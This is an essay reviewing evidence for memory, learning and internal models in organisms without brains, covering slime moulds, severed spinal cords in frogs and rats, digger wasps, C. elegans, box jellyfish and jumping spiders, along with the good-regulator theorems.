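A crawling plasmodium leaves a trail of translucent slime and tends to avoid it afterwards. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether this avoidance helps the cell escape a U-shaped trap. Glucose diffused through the agar from a goal beyond the trap, so the direct route led into the closed end of the U. In some dishes, they coated all the agar with slime beforehand, which hid the plasmodium's own trail.

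In *The brainless slime mould that remembers where its been*, Reid reports that 96% of the plasmodia on clean agar reached the goal within the 120-hour limit, taking 57 hours on average. On coated agar only 33% did, and those took 75 hours. Without a usable trail, the plasmodia also spent almost ten times as long in places where they had already been. The slime coating is unlikely to have had these effects only by hampering movement, even though slime repels the cell, because plasmodia did not need a usable trail in simpler environments.

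The trace in this case is slime left on the agar, and the cell is less likely to extend where it touches the slime. The trail marks where the plasmodium has been but carries no information about where the exit is, so it is not a map. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues (2017) found that the trail helped plasmodia in open mazes and simple labyrinths. It did not help in complex labyrinths, where a map would have led a plasmodium out of a dead end. Instead, the plasmodium could not quickly go back the way it came, apparently because its own slime was in the way.

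The response to slime varies, however. Plasmodia will cross their own trail if there is enough food beyond it. They avoid ground where starved or stressed members of the same clone have been, but are attracted to ground where well-fed ones have been. The philosophers Sims and Kiverstein (2022) regard the trail as extended cognition, meaning that part of the organism's cognition takes place outside its body. Even on this view, the stored information is a chemical on a surface, which the cell detects in the same way as any other chemical.

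A plasmodium can respond to some external cues without using memory. Murugan and colleagues (2021) found that a plasmodium can detect a heavy object at a distance by the strain that the object's weight produces in the agar. The strain lasts as long as the object is there, so the plasmodium can grow towards the object without having stored or predicted anything.

### Food recorded in the widths of the tubes

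Kramar and Alim (2021), in *Encoding memory in tube diameter hierarchy of living flow network*, looked for a trace inside the cell. In most of their experiments, they placed a small pellet of dead bacteria beside a plasmodium and photographed its network of tubes every three seconds. Within about 15 minutes, tubes near the food had widened, some to twice their former diameter, while thin tubes further away had generally shrunk. This pattern lasted until the plasmodium began to migrate towards the food, about 45 minutes after they placed the pellet. In one plasmodium they followed for about five hours, a ring of thick tubes still marked the spot when the food was almost gone.

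The widening spread through the network at about 15 micrometres a second, which matches the speed at which the flow carries particles. This is faster than diffusion but far slower than a pressure change would travel. Kramar and Alim inferred that food triggers the release of a substance that softens the tube walls and is carried along by the flow. Softened tubes stretch, and because the amount of fluid is fixed, other tubes shrink. Their model predicted that distant tubes would widen later in plasmodia that contract more slowly, and measurements on plasmodia with different rhythms matched this prediction.

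The substance remains unidentified. Kramar and Alim's leading candidate is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, because its concentration is twice as high at the advancing front as at the rear.

A lasting trace is a memory only if it affects what the organism does later. The direct test would give new food to two identical networks, only one of which had found food in that direction before. Kramar and Alim judged this futile because no two plasmodia have the same network, so they instead examined thick tubes that were already present when they added food. Thick tubes that the flow from the food reached quickly kept their width, even though the thin tubes around them shrank. An even thicker tube far from the food lost about half its diameter.

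Existing tube widths therefore affect how the network responds to new food. It is reasonable to assume that earlier meals produced those widths, since plasmodia are known to form thick tubes around food, but the experiment did not trace the effect of an identified meal on a later choice.

### Anticipating the cold

Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, exposed crawling plasmodia to cold, dry air three times at regular intervals, such as once an hour. Each exposure lasted ten minutes, according to Barone (2008) in *Slime Molds Show Surprising Degree of Intelligence*. The plasmodia slowed down each time. They slowed down again when the fourth exposure was due, even though conditions had stayed favourable. The response faded as further exposures did not come, but a single exposure could bring it back even six hours later.

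The proposed memory trace is a pattern of timing. According to BioEd Online, Nakagaki's group thinks the cell contains many biochemical oscillators with a continuous range of frequencies. In this model, regular exposures synchronise the oscillators whose period matches the interval between exposures. After the exposures stop, these oscillators complete one more cycle together, which slows the cell when the next exposure would have been due, and then they drift apart. The group also calculated that a memory of the rhythm could persist until a single later pulse triggered it.

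These calculations show that oscillators could produce the anticipation. Researchers have not identified the oscillators responsible, or disabled them to see whether the anticipation disappears. Of all the plasmodium's reported memories, this one most resembles an internal model, because the cell responds as if an event were happening when it is not. But an oscillator can continue a rhythm without representing what set it going, as a swing does after someone stops pushing it.

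### Habituation and absorbed salt

The best evidence of learning in *Physarum* concerns habituation. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) had plasmodia cross a 13 mm agar bridge once a day to reach food. For five days, the bridge contained quinine for 140 plasmodia and caffeine for 70, while 200 controls crossed plain agar. Both chemicals repel the cell, but the researchers chose doses too low to harm it.

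On the first day, controls took about an hour to enter the bridge and another hour to cross it. Plasmodia exposed to quinine took two and a half hours to enter and another four to cross, in a narrow thread. By the end of training, they crossed twice as fast. Caffeine mainly delayed entry, by almost five hours at first, and this delay also shrank.

On the sixth day, some plasmodia met the other chemical and avoided it as strongly as untrained ones did. The rest met the same chemical as before and avoided it much less than untrained plasmodia did. All of them then had plain bridges for two days. After this break, the quinine group reacted to quinine as it had on the first day, while the caffeine group had only partly recovered its aversion to caffeine.

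This is a stronger result than the one for *Mimosa*. The groups were large, and switching chemicals rules out fatigue and any general loss of sensitivity. It does not rule out a loss of sensitivity to quinine alone, and Boisseau and colleagues think the change occurs in the primary sensors rather than in any central process.

Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, looked for the memory trace using another repellent, salt. After six days on salted oats, plasmodia no longer avoided salt and contained about ten times as much sodium as controls. Those with more sodium showed less aversion. When the plasmodia were returned to plain food, they expelled most of the sodium, and earlier work had found that the aversion returns after two or three days without salt.

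A plasmodium that dries out turns into a dormant form called a sclerotium. Boussard and colleagues kept trained and untrained sclerotia for a month, revived them and put samples in front of a salt bridge. Within 24 hours, 94 of 100 trained samples had crossed, compared with 54 of 98 untrained ones. The trained sclerotia had also retained some of their extra sodium.

In the most telling test, the researchers put a drop of salt water on untrained plasmodia and waited two hours for the cells to absorb it. When placed in a salted dish, these plasmodia were as slow to start exploring as those that had absorbed plain water, but they spread faster once they started. Absorbed salt therefore reproduced part of the effect of six days' training.

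An earlier experiment by Vogel and Dussutour supports this explanation. When a habituated plasmodium fused with an untrained one, the untrained part also became less averse to the repellent, provided their cytoplasm had mixed. Vogel and Dussutour described this as the transfer of a learned behaviour. But the fused plasmodium is a single cell, so any salt one half had absorbed would circulate through both.

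Boussard and colleagues call the absorbed salt a "circulating memory". Salt outside the cell slows it by changing the voltage across its membrane, and they suggest that sodium inside may restore that voltage. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning in single cells as a change in internal state caused by a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in how the cell responds to that stimulus. Salt uptake meets this definition, but so would many kinds of acclimatisation, including a plant's hardening against frost. If this mechanism is right, a cell that has learned to ignore salt may be no different from one that has come to tolerate it.

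The evidence on salt is also inconsistent. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues (2022) found that repeated exposure made plasmodia avoid salt more, perhaps because more of it had built up inside them. Boussard and colleagues think plasmodia might also absorb and store quinine and caffeine, but they did not test this.

In *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) say the mechanism has still not been adequately explored, and they propose a different one for habituation to quinine. In their model, the plasmodium's speed is proportional to the pressure at its rear minus the pressure at its front, and a chemical in the cell controls both pressures. Quinine raises the level of this chemical at the front, which slows the cell. Some of the chemical then spreads to the rear.

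Afterwards, the level of the chemical remains raised at both ends. With the model's fitted rates, any disturbance to the usual front-to-rear difference shrinks by half in a little over an hour, so the plasmodium soon moves at normal speed on plain agar. The raised overall level takes about 31 hours to halve, so it is still there the next day. The model also assumes that quinine speeds up the chemical's breakdown at the front. When the starting level is higher, more of the chemical breaks down there, and the next exposure slows the cell less.

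The model uses only seven parameters to reproduce the faster crossings, the recovery and the unchanged speed on plain agar, but it cannot distinguish one repellent from another. If quinine and caffeine both acted in this way, habituation to quinine would also weaken the response to caffeine, and Boisseau and colleagues found that it did not. Nishi and colleagues fitted the model to crossing times and made no new measurements of pressure or chemistry in habituated cells. Measuring how much quinine a trained plasmodium contains would be a good way to test their account against one based on absorption.

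Evidence for classical conditioning in *Physarum* is much weaker. Shirakawa and colleagues (2011) paired cold with food, and the trained plasmodia later moved towards the cold, which untrained ones avoided. But temperature affects a slime mould's metabolism, speed and chemical sensing, and the plasmodia may just have habituated to the cold. The researchers conceded that simpler explanations were possible.

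### Amoebae that shape their own gradients

The social amoebae and cancer cells that Tweedy and co-workers studied in 2020 solve mazes differently, by breaking down the attractant ahead of them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Mini Version of Britain’s Royal Hedge Maze Is No Match* reports that amoebae got through a miniature of the Hampton Court hedge maze in about two hours, compared with 30 to 45 minutes for human visitors to the real maze.

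At a fork, the cell breaks down the attractant in both branches. In a dead end, nothing replaces it, so the concentration soon levels out. In the branch that leads to the source, more attractant keeps arriving, so the concentration rises with distance from the cell. The cell follows this rise and can turn away from a dead end without entering it, which looks like foresight to an observer.

In some mazes the gradient comes from the food rather than the cell. Adamatzky (2012) put food at the centre of a circular labyrinth and a plasmodium outside. The walls cut through the agar, so the attractant could spread only along the corridors, and the plasmodium followed it in by the shortest path. The plasmodia in Nakagaki's maze, by contrast, filled the corridors and then pruned themselves.

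### Whether a mechanism explains cognition away

Mallatt and colleagues regard Tweedy's result as evidence against the idea that cells navigate by conscious anticipation, because a simpler mechanism is enough to explain the behaviour.

Defenders of cognition in simple organisms can reply that the mechanism is how the organism thinks. Baluška and Levin (2016), in *On Having No Head*, hold that the internal dynamics of *Physarum* can "implement decision-making and computation". They also argue that cognition does not depend on anything unique to neurons and can arise in any network that passes signals along, combines them and changes its connections according to past activity. A plasmodium's tubes fit that description well.

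The reply is at least right that a process can have a mechanism and still be cognition, since human thought presumably has one too. Describing the neurons that fire while a person compares two routes would explain the comparison, but it would not show that no comparison took place.

But knowing the mechanism can rule out particular descriptions of the behaviour, such as deliberation. When a person compares routes, some of their brain states represent routes they have not yet taken. The tube model has no such states, because every candidate route is a real tube with fluid in it. A plasmodium that prunes itself this way therefore selects a route without deliberating. Similarly, a cell that follows a gradient it has created does not anticipate what lies round the corner.

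Whether what remains counts as cognition depends on how strictly the term is defined. The plasmodium clearly qualifies under the broad definition, and it also has a case under Rosciglione's stricter conditions. It combines signals, for example, when it chooses between rich food in bright light and poor food in the dark. Latty and Beekman (2010) found that it takes the dark option unless the food in the light is at least five times as concentrated. It can also use information that outlasts the stimulus. Rosciglione further requires that a simple stimulus-response description fail. This condition is the most open to dispute because the tube model consists only of local responses, although their combined result is hard to predict from any one of them.

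A plasmodium feeds through its tubes, and natural selection has favoured plasmodia whose tubes respond well. A river also deepens the channels that carry the most water, but it gains nothing from them. This difference is the best answer to a sceptic who points out that nobody credits rivers with decisions. It is also a reason to describe what the plasmodium does as information processing, the term that Smith-Ferguson and Beekman (2020) prefer, and perhaps as cognition.

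The tube equations produce the same path through a maze whether or not the plasmodium feels anything, so its ability to solve the maze is not evidence for or against experience. Some people hold that every living cell is conscious, but they need other grounds for this.

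## Using reflexes as a control: spinal cords, wasps, worms and jellyfish

Researchers can test whether a behaviour indicates experience by looking for it in something that probably has no experience. In their reply to Gagliano, Mallatt and colleagues used a rat's severed spinal cord as a control for the claim that learning requires feeling.

Such a control can show only that the behaviour does not guarantee consciousness. The behaviour may still be useful evidence of it. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, compares this to a library catalogue, which is a good guide to the shelves even though some of the books are out. The control also doesn't show that the behaviour is unconscious wherever it occurs. A person who steps on a tack pulls the foot away by a spinal reflex and still feels pain.

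The same behaviour can therefore be good evidence in one animal and poor evidence in another. Weir's *What It's Like To Be A Worm* discusses a scale that researchers use to judge a rat's pain from its squint, cheeks, ears and whiskers. These facial movements are reflexes. They help researchers tell when a rat is in pain if there are other reasons to think rats can feel pain, but they are not themselves good evidence that rats can feel pain.

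Everything depends on whether the control really lacks consciousness. Physiologists argued about this for half a century, mostly over frogs.

### The frog that wiped away acid

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published an experiment that students later learned from textbooks. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain but leaves its spinal cord, hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog typically uses its other foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface, instead of waving the stump.

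The first wipe could be a simple reflex. In the second, the frog seemed to choose a new way to achieve the same end. Pflüger took this as a sign of consciousness and concluded that the spinal cord produces it independently of the brain.

The philosopher Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system could have learned such movements before the operation and now carry them out mechanically. But brainless frogs also coped with situations they had probably never met. When an experimenter laid a frog on its back, held one leg straight up and put acid on that leg, the frog raised its other leg to the same position and wiped at the acid. This counts against a stored habit for that posture, but it doesn't rule out a general mechanism that steers a foot towards any irritated patch of skin.

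Some of the most impressive reports concerned frogs that had kept part of the brain. Friedrich Goltz's frogs, which hopped round a barrier towards a window, had lost only their cerebral hemispheres. According to the biologist T. H. Huxley, such a frog can still see, jump and swim, though it does nothing spontaneously. If it also loses the cerebellum, it cannot jump. If the cut is below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, the frog stops breathing and cannot turn over from its back. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that even this frog will switch feet to wipe away acid, so Pflüger's result holds even for the spinal cord on its own.

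Physiologists soon agreed on these facts but disagreed about how to interpret them. The English writer and physiologist George Henry Lewes argued that a brainless frog showed every behaviour that anyone chose as the sign of sensation. If he was right, either the brainless frog felt something, or an intact frog's behaviour was no evidence that the intact frog did.

Lewes also cut the cord of an otherwise intact frog halfway down its back. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled with its front legs and dragged the hind ones. When he irritated the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front ones lay still. He reasoned that if stillness proved the hind legs had no will in the first case, it proved the same of the front legs in the second. He preferred to say that each segment had its own will.

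Huxley took the other side of the dilemma, arguing in 1874 that consciousness exists but has no more effect on behaviour than a steam whistle has on the locomotive that carries it. He also denied that the spinal cord was conscious, because serious injury to the front of the human brain abolishes consciousness and frogs are probably like humans in this respect. Lewes answered that destroying the medulla stops breathing, yet nobody would call the medulla the organ of breathing and ignore the lungs. Huxley conceded that he could not logically refute the view that a severed cord had a separate consciousness but no way to express it, though he saw no reason to believe it.

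William James thought such arguments could go on for ever, because anyone could use the similarity between the cord and the brain to "level up or level down". In Klein's account, most physiologists had sided with Huxley by about 1900 because explaining behaviour by reflexes had proved so productive, not because an experiment had settled the dispute. That success is a good reason to study the cord as a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that the cord feels nothing.

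### Conditioning in a severed cord

Modern versions of the experiment use rats. A surgeon cuts the cord in the upper chest, so that the part serving the hind legs and tail has no connection with the brain. In 1996 Robin Joynes and James Grau reported that this part could learn by classical conditioning.

The conditioned stimulus was a mild shock to a hind leg, and the unconditioned stimulus was a strong shock to the tail, which makes the tail slower to flick away from heat for a while. After 30 pairings, the leg shock alone slowed the tail flick more than did a cue the rats had received equally often but never with the tail shock. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reports two more resemblances to conditioning in intact animals. The cord learned less if the rats had already received the leg shock many times on its own, and less if a more noticeable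 cue accompanied the leg shock.

However, the leg shock slowed the tail flick somewhat even before training, so pairing may have preserved or strengthened an existing effect instead of creating a new link. Grau and Joynes (2005) counted such changes as learning in *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning*. Reilly and Schachtman (2005) objected in a commentary, *Pavlovian Conditioning Requires Ruling Out Nonassociative Factors to Claim Conditioning Occurred*. Grau's group answers that supposedly neutral cues in ordinary conditioning experiments usually have some effect of their own too.

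This matters to the argument about plants because Mallatt and colleagues call the spinal experiment the clearest demonstration that classical conditioning is not conscious. If the cord only strengthens responses it already has, it is a weaker control for a plant that forms a new association. No plant has reliably formed one, but the control would matter most if a plant did.

### A leg that learns to stay raised

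The second kind of spinal learning depends on the results of an action. The method comes from Horridge's 1962 study, *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects*. Horridge hung up a headless cockroach or locust and gave it repeated shocks whenever its foot fell below a certain level. Over about half an hour, the insect held its leg up for longer and longer. A second insect received the same shocks at the same moments, wherever its own foot was. When each was later shocked only for lowering its own leg, the first insect received fewer shocks.

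The psychologist Russell Church pointed out that this comparison is biased. Imagine two mechanical legs that lift when shocked and then sink at varying speeds. Whenever the first leg, the "master", reaches the bottom, both legs are shocked. The second, "yoked" leg sometimes reaches the bottom earlier and stays there until the master's next shock. The yoked leg therefore spends more time down, although neither leg has learned anything.

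Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, repeated the experiment on rats with severed cords and used a measure that avoids this bias. Each rat rested in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. When an electrode on one paw touched salt water, the master rat received a shock to a muscle that lifted the foot. The researchers measured the average length of each lift, minute by minute:

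lift duration = (60 seconds − time in the water) / (number of lifts + 1)

For example, a rat that lifts its foot 18 times in a minute and has it in the water for three seconds scores 57/19, or three seconds. A rat that lifts its foot twice and has it in the water for 0.3 seconds scores about 20 seconds. Church's mechanical master would not improve on this measure, because it lifts its leg at least as often as the yoked one. The master rats' lifts grew steadily longer over 30 minutes, but the yoked rats' lifts did not.

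In further tests, the rats did not learn if the shock began 100 milliseconds after the foot touched the water, but they learned as usual if it began on time and ended 100 milliseconds late. The cord was therefore not learning that lifting the foot brings relief. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, suggest that the position of the leg becomes a signal for the shock and begins to trigger a lift by itself. In that case, the apparent learning from consequences may be a form of classical conditioning.

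Mallatt and colleagues call this true operant learning, though limited to one response. The same shock cannot train the leg to extend, and other rewards or punishments cannot train it to lift. Grau's group prefers the broader term "instrumental", because the cord modifies an existing reflex. The term matters because Mallatt and colleagues treat an advanced capacity for operant learning as a mark of feeling. They need the word "advanced" because, if the spinal rat's isolated cord can adjust a response to its consequences and still feel nothing, evidence of feeling has to come from something more flexible.

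The leg can keep its trained posture without the spinal cord. Cutting the nerve to the leg before training prevented learning, but the leg did not drop when researchers cut the nerve after training or removed the part of the cord that the learning had depended on. The posture faded when they blocked the chemical signal between nerve and muscle, and trained muscles had more receptors for that signal. At least part of this memory is therefore in the connection between nerve and muscle.

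ScienceAlert describes a more recent version of the experiment in mice. The researchers swapped the roles of the trained and untrained mice a day later and found that the learned response had lasted. They then tested six kinds of genetically altered mice to identify the nerve cells responsible.

### Helplessness without a brain

Intact animals that have received shocks they could not control often fail to avoid later shocks even when they can. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, a name that suggests the animal has given up. Grau's group found a similar effect in the severed cord. When yoked rats were later able to avoid shocks by keeping a leg raised, they did not learn to, even though they lifted the leg more often than any other group.

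Six minutes of uncontrollable shocks, about 180 in all, prevented learning for up to 48 hours. Earlier shocks to the other leg or the tail had the same effect. A drug that blocks the body's own opioids temporarily reversed the deficit, as it does in intact rats. Rats that had first received controllable shocks did not develop the deficit. The cord can produce the same pattern of failure as helplessness in people, but without the accompanying belief that nothing one does will matter.

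The cord can also distinguish regular shocks from irregular ones. Grau and colleagues found that 180 shocks impaired learning whether or not the intervals between them varied. After 900 shocks, only rats shocked at varying intervals were impaired. Randomly leaving out half of the regular shocks made no difference, as long as the rest came at their usual times. The researchers attribute this to the spinal circuit that generates the rhythm of walking, because cutting it off from the learning region removed the benefit of regular shocks. Like the slime mould that slowed down when cold air was due, the cord seems to keep time with an oscillator.

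The evidence for memory in headless cockroaches is less secure. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, trained cockroaches for six minutes and retrained them up to three hours later. Those retrained within half an hour received far fewer shocks than during their original training, which looked like memory. But a trained leg sinks back slowly, so the cockroaches tested soonest began with the leg already high. Once Willner allowed for the leg's starting position, the time since training had no significant effect.

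Willner then trained cockroaches to lower the leg, a task in which this problem does not arise. They learned, but 15 minutes later they did no better than at first. The yoked cockroaches learned poorly for up to an hour after uncontrollable shocks, and Willner thought this was the only result that might be genuine memory. So a headless cockroach may retain something like helplessness for longer than it retains a useful response.

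### Whether the isolated cord feels nothing

All these experiments can serve as controls only if the isolated cord is not conscious, as Mallatt and colleagues assume. Grau and colleagues write that spinal rats perceive no pain, because the surgeon has cut the fibres that carry sensation to the brain. This is a good reason to think the rat's brain feels nothing from its legs, but Pflüger and Lewes were asking whether the cord itself is conscious.

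Evidence from people has the same gap. A person with a severed spinal cord may pull a foot away when someone tickles the sole, but will report feeling nothing there. That report comes from the brain, and a separate consciousness in the cord would have no way to contribute to it.

Few scientists now take seriously the possibility that an isolated spinal cord is conscious, but some who argue that plants are conscious do. Arthur Reber and František Baluška hold that every living cell is conscious, including those in the human body. If so, the cells of an isolated cord are conscious, and the cord can't serve as an unconscious control. Mallatt and colleagues object that brain injuries reduce human consciousness while the loss of other cells does not. But Lewes's reply to Huxley applies here too, because a patient can describe only the consciousness that depends on the brain.

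It is still reasonable to assume that a severed spinal cord doesn't feel. There is no positive sign of a second mind below a spinal injury, and the cord lacks most of the structures that theories of consciousness treat as important. But the experiments rely on this assumption without testing it, so Gagliano could keep inferring feeling from learning if she accepted that a severed cord also feels.

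### The wasp that was said to repeat itself

People have also used whole animals as examples of behaviour without a mind, and the best known is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, she repeats this every time the cricket is moved. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the wasp famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" to describe it.

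The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the evidence in *The Sphex story* (2013). The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre first described the repetition in 1879, after moving one wasp's cricket about 40 times. But Fabre also found wasps in another colony that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three moves. Keijzer reviewed observations up to a study published in 1985 and found mixed results throughout. Some wasps repeat the inspection many times, but endless repetition is not the norm. Writers in cognitive science had kept retelling the anecdote without mentioning the exceptions.

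Even 40 inspections of the burrow would be weaker evidence than the story suggests. Moving the cricket puts the wasp back in the situation where inspection normally comes next, and an intruder may have entered the open burrow in the meantime. Repeated inspection would suggest that a fixed sequence controls this part of her behaviour, but she might still feel something as she carried it out. The wasp is therefore a poor control, because the behaviour varies and there is no independent reason to be confident that she lacks experience.

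### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a more promising case because biologists know its nervous system well. It has 302 neurons, and Sydney Brenner's team in Cambridge published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The team cut worms into several thousand slices and traced the neurons from one electron-microscope image to the next.

The worm finds bacteria by following taste, smell, touch and moisture. If it loses the trail, it searches in a regular pattern until it picks up another cue. Mallatt and colleagues use the worm to represent non-conscious animals and compare its search to the circling growth of a plant shoot. They contrast both with spiders that can plan a detour to prey they no longer see.

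But the worm also makes trade-offs. Researchers have put a barrier of harmful copper ions or concentrated fructose between a worm and the smell of food. Worms cross more readily when the barrier is weaker or the smell is stronger, and how recently they have eaten also affects whether they cross. Many researchers have taken such trade-offs as good evidence of feeling. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that pleasure and displeasure evolved as a common currency for comparing different needs. He found, for instance, that people put up with cold or muscle pain for longer when he paid them more.

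The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine drew the opposite conclusion in 2020. She argued that a system of 302 neurons is too simple for consciousness, so if the worm can make trade-offs, then trade-offs are not good evidence of feeling. Here the worm serves as a control, as the spinal cord did, and the same reply is available. Someone who trusts trade-offs as evidence can conclude that the worm does feel.

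Oressia Zalucki, Deborah Brown and Brian Key tried to improve on this argument by finding the circuit responsible. They studied how worms respond to octanol, a repellent chemical, when food may lie in the same direction. A worm with plenty of food turns away quickly but soon comes back, while a hungry worm hesitates longer before retreating and then stays away longer. Zalucki and colleagues used earlier experiments to piece together a circuit of five neurons that could explain the difference. Two detect the food and the octanol, two adjust the response, and one passes the command to the neurons that control movement.

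Weir explains that this circuit is organised like reflex circuits in mammals, such as the one that makes a muscle contract when stretched. Since the mammalian circuits work unconsciously, the worm's probably does too. This is a better argument than counting neurons, but it partly assumes that spinal reflexes involve no feeling, so it cannot be used as evidence for that assumption. It also applies to only one decision and leaves open what the other 297 neurons do.

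Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch suggest keeping trade-offs as evidence but requiring more than the worm has shown, such as weighing future risks and combining information from many sources. This seems right, because a behaviour that five neurons can explain should count for little by itself, but more demanding trade-offs may still be informative.

There is also reason to be careful about calling the worm simple. The OpenWorm project has spent about 15 years trying to simulate its nervous system well enough to run a robotic body, and has not finished. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not everything that happens inside and between them. "Reflex-driven" describes some of the worm's responses well, but hunger alters those responses, and nobody has yet explained all the worm's behaviour in terms of reflexes.

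### Jellyfish that learn to avoid obstacles

Jellyfish have neurons but no central brain. In many species, pacemaker cells in the rhopalia, small sensory organs around the edge of the bell, set the rhythm of swimming. When a pacemaker fires, the signal travels through nerve nets in the bell, and the bell contracts. This process doesn't seem to require a plan or an internal picture of the surroundings. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that jellyfish might have a meaningless kind of experience, like white noise, as a side effect of nerve activity, but there is no test for this.

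Box jellyfish have more elaborate senses. *Tripedalia cystophora*, a Caribbean species about a centimetre across, hunts among mangrove roots and has 24 eyes, six on each of its four rhopalia. It avoids the roots by turning away when they look dark enough against the water. Contrast is an unreliable guide to distance, though, because even a nearby root looks fainter in murky water.

In *Associative learning in the box jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora* (2023), Jan Bielecki and colleagues tested whether the jellyfish could adjust to this. They put jellyfish in a round tank with faint grey and white stripes on its wall. The grey bars looked like distant roots, and at first the jellyfish often bumped into the wall. Within minutes they kept about 50% further from it, turned away successfully four times as often and hit it half as often. Jellyfish in a plain grey tank did not improve, since they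 could bump into the wall but had no stripes to associate with the bumps.

The researchers then removed rhopalia from the animals and showed them moving bars. An isolated rhopalium did not respond to faint grey bars at first. After the researchers paired the bars with weak electrical pulses that imitated a collision, the rhopalium began to send the signals that normally make the jellyfish turn away. A rhopalium has only about 1,000 neurons, yet it can change its response by combining what its eyes detect with the effect of a bump.

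Bielecki and colleagues call the behaviour of the whole jellyfish operant conditioning, and argue that associative learning may be a basic property of nervous systems. They studied an avoidance turn that the jellyfish already makes, so the learning may be as limited as the spinal rat's. Still, it is hard to call an animal purely reflex-driven when experience changes the contrast at which it turns.

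Unlike the worm and wasp experiments, this one includes a control from the same animal. If a detached rhopalium has no experience, this kind of learning is not evidence that the whole jellyfish has any. Anyone who takes such learning as evidence of experience would have to allow for four separate centres of experience in one jellyfish, as Lewes did for the segments of his frog. Some philosophers would presume that all animals, including jellyfish, are conscious, but this learning gives that presumption little independent support.

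## Testing whether an organism uses an internal model

A box jellyfish that turns away from a grey bar is responding to something in front of it. An organism with an internal model could also respond to things it cannot currently sense, and researchers can test for such a model in several ways. The results are easy to misread because "model" also has a weak sense that applies to both thermostats and spiders.

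### Weak and strong models

The weak sense comes from a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, considered a regulator that must keep outcomes steady while the system around it varies. They measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and increases as outcomes become more varied. The best regulator makes the entropy as low as possible.

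To prove Conant and Ashby's theorem, suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could then do better by favouring one action. For example, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, but outcomes with probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of only 0.47 bits. So in any given state, the best regulator never mixes actions that have different outcomes. If two actions have the same outcome, using both gains nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator uses only one. It therefore takes exactly one action in each state of the system. This mapping from states to actions is all that the theorem requires of a model.

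Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that a brain which regulates efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not cover every good regulator. They acknowledged that others might do equally well while being unnecessarily complex. The theorem also counts a mapping from states to actions as a model, which is a very modest requirement. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 °C and off above it meets this requirement because it has one action for each temperature, but it stores nothing about the room. A leaf whose pores close as it dries out also counts as a model in this sense.

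Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers all good regulators, using a different idea of a model. They consider pairs (x, y), where x is a state of the organism or device and y is a state of its environment. Regulation works if there is a set R of acceptable pairs such that any pair in R always leads to another pair in R. An observer can then treat the organism in state x as "believing" that the environment is in one of the states

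ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Virgo and colleagues proved that these attributed beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after each action and new sensation, the beliefs still include every possibility a careful reasoner would have to allow.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, with an internal state that changes with every clue. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the model belongs partly to the observer, because another observer could attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system. A plant that keeps its water content within safe limits has a model in this sense, but this follows from the fact that it regulates its water and is not a further discovery about the plant.

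The claim is worth testing only if "model" is meant in a stronger sense. In this sense, a model is an internal state that persists when the organism can no longer sense what the state stands for, that an experimenter could in principle decode from the tissue, and that can guide actions the organism has not performed before. The first condition excludes thermostats. The second ensures that the model is more than an observer's way of describing the behaviour. The third excludes habits, which also persist but can only repeat what has worked in the past.

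### Removing the trail: jumping spiders

The most direct test is to remove every cue that could lead the organism to its goal. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* are good subjects because they hunt other spiders, have excellent eyesight and sometimes take detours of more than a metre to reach their prey.

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, put each *Portia* spider on top of a 25 cm cylinder. From there it could see two dishes, each at the end of a raised route made from a bent metal rod. One dish held a lure made from a dead spider. To reach the lure, the *Portia* had to climb down, walk across the floor and climb the pole at the start of the correct route. It could not see the lure again until it was well along that route.

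The researchers chose the dish at random. They treated the lure to remove its smell and wiped the apparatus with acetone after each test, so that no spider could follow the trail of an earlier one. They had reared all the spiders in the laboratory and tested each only once, so none could have learned the route.

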